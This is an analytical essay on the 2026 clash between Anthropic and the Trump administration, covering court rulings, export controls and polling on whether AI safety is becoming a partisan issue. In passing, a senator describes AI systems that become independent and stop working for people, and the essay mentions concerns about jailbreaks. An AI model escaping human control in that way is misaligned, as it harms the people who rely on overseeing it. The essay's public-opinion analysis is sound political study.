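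Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress didn't intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

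The judges didn't split along party lines. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson. Joe Biden appointed Lin.

Anthropic's supporters in court did not all come from the left. In the D.C. Circuit, they included Catholic theologians, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google. In California, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), part of a free-market group, filed a brief for the company. So did the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), together with the libertarian Cato Institute and others. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

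### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth did not give the advance notice Congress required.

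Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objected, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply-chain risk.

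The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a small sample. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force until the court acts.

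### The spring thaw

Some officials never treated Anthropic as an enemy. Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract on 4 March, writing, "I think we are very close here." He sent the email the day after the designation and two days after he had called the company an unacceptable threat.

Relations improved further after 7 April, when Anthropic announced that it would use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials on the model and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

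Neither of the simplest explanations, fear of sabotage or political retaliation, easily fits what the government did. It gave Anthropic a role in protecting government networks, which officials would hardly have done if they had really feared that the company would poison its software. They also invited its chief executive to discuss working together, which they wouldn't have done if they had wanted to ruin the company because of its politics.

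The thaw is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks. Lin had suspended Trump's order on 26 March, so agencies were free to use Anthropic's products again. Mythos could find security flaws that the government badly needed to know about, so officials could want to use it while still resenting Anthropic. The Pentagon also kept defending both designations in court.

### The export controls of June 2026

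In June the government acted against Anthropic again, this time through the Commerce Department. Early in the second week of the month, the company released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned about jailbreaks that Thursday. According to Uren, in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, the department had told Anthropic by Friday evening that no foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Ingram writes that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, three days after their release.

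The government had given little sign that it would object to Fable's release. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* notes that Trump's programme for testing new models was voluntary and not yet running, so on paper Anthropic could release the model without explicit permission. The essay adds that common sense weighed against doing so, because the company was still in a bitter dispute with the administration.

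Axios, relying on many anonymous sources, blamed personality clashes for the breakdown. Willison (2026) called its report the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" on the affair. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* called the controls absurd but declined to guess how much they resulted from hostility left over from the Pentagon dispute: "I don't know, and neither do you."

The case that the government was retaliating is much weaker here than it was in February. The warning came from the head of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had no obvious wish to harm the company. Officials named a specific technical problem and lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had dealt with it. To resolve the February dispute, the government wanted Anthropic to give up its position on how the military should use AI.

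Hostility may still have affected how the government responded. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have given it a few days to fix the problem before barring all foreign nationals from using the models.

The controls also exposed Trump's supporters in the technology industry to a charge of hypocrisy, since critics can say that investors accepted powers under Trump that they had feared under Biden. Andreessen says he turned towards Trump because he feared government control over AI under Biden. Under Trump, one department took two leading models off the market within about a day.

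The charge is partly fair. Someone who objects in principle to officials deciding who may release a model should object just as much when the developer is Anthropic. But Andreessen's main fear was that officials would protect big companies from start-ups, and the June order hurt a big company. Sacks also spoke out against hysterical controls the following month.

### Contract, security, ideology and anger

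The contract dispute explains the timing of the February measures better than anything else. Anthropic's politics were already known in 2025, when the government cleared it for classified work and signed new agreements with it. Sacks attacked the company that October, but no official took action against it. The government punished Anthropic only when it rejected a term that Hegseth wanted in every AI contract. If Anthropic had signed, it would probably have kept the work, regardless of what officials thought of its donors.

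But a contract dispute doesn't explain the severity of the government's actions. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually buys elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers. To switch, he didn't need to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their customer service, and Trump didn't need to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies.

Security could justify removing Claude from some military systems. A commander should know in advance whether a model will refuse an order, and the D.C. Circuit was entitled to take that concern seriously. But the government's own record shows that security doesn't explain everything it did. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, Michael kept negotiating, and the department dropped the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off.

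The remaining explanations are ideology and personal anger, which are difficult to separate. Trump and Hegseth called the company woke and unpatriotic and mocked effective altruism, and a Trump adviser's memo made similar complaints in September 2026. These words show that ideology affected how Trump and Hegseth saw the dispute, but not that it caused the punishment, since politicians often use familiar insults when they are angry about something else. Hegseth's talk of "arrogance" and "betrayal", and Michael's complaints about the press, suggest that both felt a supplier had defied and embarrassed them in public.

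Some of the alarm came from people who had worked for Trump, including a former White House AI policy adviser who explained in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026) why he thought the conflict was so dangerous.

Most probably, a real disagreement about military AI started the fight, and officials' anger at Anthropic's public defiance, made worse by their dislike of its politics, turned a lost contract into a campaign against the company. If so, the orders of 27 February were retaliation, and were political in the ordinary sense. There is much less evidence that officials punished Anthropic for helping Democrats. The best test would be to see how officials treated a company friendly to Trump that publicly refused the same term, but Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's other suppliers had ever raised such concerns.

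## Is AI safety becoming a cause of one party?

Anthropic's accusers describe AI safety as a Democratic cause. Its donors lean Democratic, but its allies and many of its arguments don't. AI safety could still become one, because voters often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from politicians they trust. If Republicans keep hearing that only Democrats worry about AI, some may stop worrying about it.

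### How voters learn which side they are on

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have no settled opinion on most policies. They pick up arguments from the news and answer pollsters based on whichever arguments come to mind. They reject arguments that clash with their political loyalties only if they notice the clash, and they often notice it because of who is speaking. When such a signal comes from party leaders or party media, political scientists call it an elite cue.

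Zaller argued that when the leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share the leaders' view. When the leaders disagree, these people move furthest apart because they have heard what their side thinks. People who ignore politics change little in either case.

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested the strength of party cues in *Party over Policy* (2003). He gave liberal and conservative students either a generous or a harsh proposal for welfare payments. Students who knew nothing about the parties' positions judged the proposal by its content, so liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one. Students who learned that their own party backed a proposal mostly backed it too, whether it was generous or harsh. Their party's position also changed what they believed the facts of the policy were. They denied that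 it had influenced them, but thought it would influence their opponents.

Cohen's participants were students reading about invented policies, and later work found weaker effects. In experiments published in 2011, John Bullock found that even a modest description of a policy affected readers at least as much as the party cue did. But few voters will read a description of an AI bill, so many will have only the cue.

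Zaller's account predicts that Republicans who follow politics closely will turn against AI safety first, and only to the extent that Republican leaders agree with one another. Cohen's results suggest that the same testing requirement could be popular with Republicans if Trump proposed it and unpopular if a Democrat did. Both suggest that the parties will split over bills and politicians before they split over whether AI is dangerous, because a bill is easier to associate with a party than a fear is.

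### The climate precedent

Sacks has called AI "the new climate change", and advocates of AI safety fear the comparison because opinion on climate change split along party lines. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008, the gap between them was more than 30 percentage points.

*Party Cues in the News*, by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, compared decades of news coverage with opinion polls. It found that Democratic politicians who endorsed climate science appeared in the news more often than Republican politicians who denied it, and that increases in Democratic messages came before increases in Republican doubt. Republican voters seem to have reacted against Democrats as well as followed their own party. This differs from a common explanation, that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks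 taught Republicans to doubt the science. The order of events doesn't prove the cause, since a new climate bill could bring Democrats into the news and also give Republicans a separate reason for doubt.

If the same thing happens with AI, speeches by Bernie Sanders could do more to turn Republicans against AI safety than anything Sacks posts. By the same logic, Democrats who hear Trump dismiss the danger may worry more.

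The comparison with climate change is imperfect. Prominent Democrats such as Al Gore adopted that cause early, while the most prominent partisan statement about AI in 2026 came from a Republican president, who called the fears a "hoax". Conservatives such as Hawley and Bannon publicly disagree with him, so Republican voters hear conflicting views. The rules also affect different people. Climate rules can raise the price of petrol and threaten jobs in oil and coal states, whereas rules for frontier developers mostly burden a few companies in San Francisco and Seattle. A Republican truck driver has less to lose from an AI law than from a carbon tax, and may think AI is the bigger threat to his job.

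Researchers could repeat Cohen's experiment for AI by describing the same testing requirement to everyone, telling a random half that a Republican proposed it and the other half that a Democrat did. Ordinary polls are weaker evidence of the effect of party cues because they compare different questions or different months, but they do show where the parties have begun to diverge.

### Concern about AI

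In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. Democrats had only recently become as worried as Republicans when Sacks made his accusation that October, which is not what one would expect if Democrats had manufactured the fear.

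*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 7 to 16 October 2025, when Sacks first attacked Anthropic. It found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The difference by age was much larger, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 giving this answer, compared with 44.1% of those over 65.

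The parties were still close in the early summer of 2026. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Trump's "hoax" remarks and the September campaign against effective altruism followed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. In that survey, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22.

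The national total had barely changed, at 64% in the AP-NORC survey and 63% in a February survey described in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). One would expect this if party cues had sorted people who were already worried, with Republicans following Trump and Democrats reacting against him.

The 17-point change is too large to be sampling error alone, but differences between the two polls may explain part of it. YouGov and NORC recruit people and word their questions differently, and they may not classify independents who lean towards a party in the same way. Only a pollster who asked the same question before and after September, and reported the answers by party, could show how much of the change is real.

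The question had also taken on a partisan meaning by late September. The heads of several AI companies had just called for slower development and Trump had rejected the idea, so a Republican could answer based on the president's position. Others may worry about AI's dangers but not its speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, who said she had "all the normal concerns" about AI but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

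The same survey found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump's campaign had apparently not persuaded Republican voters that Democrats had made up the risk of losing control of AI.

Americans' worry about AI generally rose between polls that asked the same question. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), which covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a later poll in the series. These results are evidence against the idea that the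 September campaign calmed the public, but national totals can't show whether opinion changed similarly in both parties.

Most voters who worry about AI do not treat it as a top priority. The Argument (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June and found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still ranked other issues higher. In Zaller's terms, people this inattentive to the politics of AI may not have received any party's message yet, in which case both parties could still shape many voters' opinions.

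### Support for rules

A majority of each party also wants the government to regulate AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 68% of 4,446 adults surveyed in August 2025, before Sacks's posts, said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and that the result held across partisan groups. Since then, the size of the partisan gap has depended heavily on the question asked.

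The gap between the parties is small when pollsters ask about a general aim. In May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought that AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran that survey together for Fox News, so neither side alone controlled the wording. Four months later, in the week of Trump's "hoax" remark, an online survey called *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first, and 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. The two questions differ, but the gap was 6 points in the first survey and 7 in the second.

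The gap between the parties is wider when the question is about the government's record. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes a February and March survey of 1,330 citizens, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Because Trump is president, this answer is partly a criticism of him, so some Republicans who want stricter rules may have been reluctant to give it.

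In October 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The 19-point gap is slightly smaller than the one Annenberg found in the winter. So although Republicans may have become less likely to say that AI is moving too fast, there is no comparable sign that they turned against regulation in September. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that, among likely voters as a whole, 61% said in March that the government needed to regulate AI and 64% said so in mid-September, a rise within the margin of error.

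A University of Maryland survey fits Bullock's research well, and suggests that party may matter little when voters consider what a rule would do. It asked people about requiring companies to disclose, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. Respondents saw an argument that the rule was government overreach and an argument that auditors need the information. Most found the first argument convincing but still supported the rule, including 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats.

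Advocates of regulation often cite polls by the AI Policy Institute, which shares their aims. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. That choice of answers favours the institute's side, because even Sacks accepts some federal rules, and a voter who wanted only light ones would presumably have chosen guardrails. However, the institute's results by party are close to those of pollsters without a cause to promote. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports a later study by the institute in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured guardrails, almost the same as Fox News found when it asked about protecting the public. In June, 64% of Republicans told the institute that they wanted a formal review of advanced models,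 close to the 61% who told Reuters and Ipsos in October that they wanted stricter regulation.

Republicans and Democrats disagree on particular remedies. In the October poll, 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanted to limit data centre construction, as 商傳媒 reported. In Balara's survey, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Both questions resemble older disputes over the environment and international agreements, and many people probably answered them according to their views on those disputes.

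For safety advocates, it therefore matters what else is in a bill. Testing models for dangerous abilities is popular with Republicans, but a bill that combined testing with a halt to data centres, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, would give many of them a reason to oppose the whole package. Trump's own policy has a similar problem with Republican voters. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told Politico that they were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome" (quoted in *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026)).

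### Trust in the parties

Voters divide far more sharply when a pollster names politicians. Annenberg asked respondents whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, the gap on whether the government had done too little was 24 points.

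This is the closest the polls come to Cohen's experiment, but the resemblance is loose. People may answer the question about Harris out of loyalty to her, without knowing anything she has said about AI. The 65-point gap therefore shows how divided Americans could become over AI if they came to see it mainly as a contest between party leaders. They may not already disagree that much about what the rules should be.

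Even so, the gap on AI was the smallest of the eight issues. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI regulation, 22% of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, concluded that concern about AI is bipartisan and that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

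People's trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. In February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans, a reversal according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The Annenberg survey that began the same day as Pew's shows that Democrats still wanted rules. Many of them probably doubted that Trump's officials would write or enforce good ones.

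This complicates the case for a permanent federal regulator such as the one Anthropic has proposed. A Democrat may want the agency but not under Trump, and a Republican who trusts it now may stop trusting it under the next Democratic president. An AI regulator could therefore have majority support from each party at different times, but never from both at once.

Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 15 September 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%.

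Pollsters often get different results, but these two agreed fairly closely on other subjects. Democrats led on the economy by 7 points in the first poll and 6 in the second, and on immigration by 7 and 3. On AI, the margin moved 15 points towards Democrats, almost entirely because the Republican share fell from 42% to 29%. Trump's remarks may have reduced trust in his party without increasing trust in Democrats. Differences in wording could also explain the change, since Quinnipiac recorded 13% who said there was no difference between the parties and 16% with no opinion.

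Many people say they trust neither party on AI when pollsters offer that option. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey 23% preferred Democrats on AI, 21% preferred Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders add that only about half of each party thought its own side was better equipped to handle AI. In April, Fox News (2026) had found that 84% of Republicans chose their own party when asked which would handle AI better. The difference suggests that much of the partisan loyalty in such polls comes from making people choose a party. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from late February and early March in which 33% of voters thought neither party was doing well on AI and another 24% saw little difference between the parties.

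Republicans also approve of Trump's AI policy less than they approve of his presidency overall. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his work as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and most of the rest were unsure or opposed. By November, 56% of all registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

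The table puts the questions in order of the gap between the parties.

| What people said | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew Research Center |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 | Eom and colleagues |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
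| Protect the public before promoting innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 | Balara |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 | International Business Times |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |
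| Harris would regulate AI better than Trump | February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

### Safety and the race with China

The strongest Republican argument against a slowdown is that AI may be dangerous, but China taking the lead would be more dangerous. Until September 2026, this argument had persuaded few voters. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported in December, eight in ten respondents favoured careful development and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour moving fast, but most Republicans still favoured careful development.

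In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk according to 43% of voters, while 33% said strict rules were. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation as the bigger risk (48% to 42%). These results would have given a Republican politician little electoral reason to campaign against AI rules.

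A Politico poll in September found more resistance. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans in the poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Many who saw the risk but opposed slowing down may have thought that China would build the same technology with less care, or they may have meant only that extinction was conceivable. The Argument asked in its survey whether extinction was likely, and less than half as many agreed.

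International Business Times reported that a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month found that 73% of Americans thought safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping the country ahead, while 23% thought the lead mattered more. This conflicts with Politico's result, probably because the questions were worded differently. People could tell Reuters/Ipsos that safety mattered more while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway, but Politico asked its respondents to accept that it might fall behind.

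So Republican support for a proposal is likely to depend more on how much it slows AI development than on its purpose. Incident reports and outside audits are therefore more likely to win support than a pause that binds only American companies. Chip controls partly answer the objection about China, and a Republican hawk can support them without trusting Anthropic.

### Republicans in Congress

Voters take party cues from legislators as well as the president, and Republican legislators did not unite behind Trump's "hoax" claim in September. More than a dozen told the television network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). If Republican legislators had united behind the claim, Zaller's account would have predicted a quick change among attentive Republican voters.

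Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's position "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was real and that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading developers had seen. He said this a few days after the Defense Department had mocked the movement behind much of Anthropic's early funding. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he didn't regard the concerns as a hoax, and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier".

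A dozen or so is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and the others may have agreed with Trump or preferred to say nothing. Tillis was not running for re-election, so he risked little by contradicting the president. But Cramer, Norman and Van Drew were usually loyal to Trump, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium in 2025 had already shown that Republicans would oppose the White House on AI when its position was unpopular.

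House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president, accusing people of creating a catastrophe 49 days before an election and saying that Trump meant only "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". This defence narrowed Trump's claim. A person could agree with Johnson that extinction within a decade is a scare story and still want the government to test advanced models.

Trump's own message then became less clear. In September he had written that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail AI needed. At the end of the month he said several major developers had agreed to follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, though the agreement set no penalty for breaking them. Republican voters who followed his lead would have had trouble telling whether he considered AI safety a hoax or a real concern, since he had just negotiated an agreement on it.

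The bills now before Congress have more Democratic than Republican backers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, leads the FRONTIER Act, whose revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who managed Trump's first impeachment trial, leads the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. All three bills would let the government block models it considered dangerous and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws.

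Hawley's bill with Blumenthal shows that a Republican can sponsor an ambitious proposal. But Democrats will run the committees from January 2027, choose the witnesses and appear most often in news coverage of AI bills. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, this kind of coverage precedes Republican doubt. Schiff is an especially risky messenger, since many Republicans know him mainly as Trump's prosecutor. Some Republicans might find his bill easier to support if Hawley had introduced it.

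### The choices open to advocates

Safety groups can decide whom to recruit, how to raise money and whether to commit to a party, though they can't control what Trump or Schiff says.

Research on elite cues supports recruiting conservative messengers. A Republican who would dismiss a warning from Sanders may listen to the same warning from Bannon or Kennedy. The approach has worked best where conservatives already had their own reasons, such as protecting children or jobs. Those reasons also limit the approach, because some of these allies may want only a law on chatbots and teenagers.

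Safety groups also risk seeming to buy support, as the suspicions about Humans First show. If a group secretly funds a conservative campaign, exposure could discredit conservatives who had reached the same view independently. Open funding would draw criticism from the start but leave less to expose. Advocates would also have to accept that allies such as Bannon, who is useful to them because he is clearly not a Democrat, will say things they dislike.

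Keeping a distance from large donors would address a different complaint. Groups could publish all their funding, look for smaller donors, and keep research separate from lobbying. This might reassure congressional staff, who read reports and sometimes check who paid for them. It would probably have little effect on ordinary voters, most of whom have no opinion of Dustin Moskovitz. It also wouldn't stop the accusations soon, because critics can keep citing old grants. Many groups depend on Coefficient Giving and might have to dismiss researchers if they gave up its money.

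The third possibility is an open alliance with the Democrats. Its supporters can point out that Democrats favour regulation more than Republicans do in most polls, that they have just won Congress, and that a party which adopts an issue will spend time and political capital on it. A cause with lukewarm support in both parties can go years without legislation, and bipartisan concern about AI has not yet produced a federal safety law.

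This strategy is unlikely to produce a federal law until at least January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats can't reach without many Republicans. An alliance that drove those Republicans away would make a federal law less likely while Trump is president, no matter how enthusiastic Democrats became.

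A law passed by one party can also be short-lived. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and in 2025 Republicans ended or cut back many of them. Rules for AI developers would be vulnerable in the same way if only one party supported them, and a company deciding whether to invest in safety testing might wonder if the requirement would outlast the next election.

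The case for working mainly with Democrats is stronger in the states. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI, and Democratic majorities there can pass more without Republican votes. But Republican states matter too, because a rule that Texas or Utah shares with California is much harder for Washington politicians to describe as a blue-state plot. Even so, a Republican sponsor doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. In Utah, the White House opposed a bill on safety plans from Doug Fiefia, a Republican.
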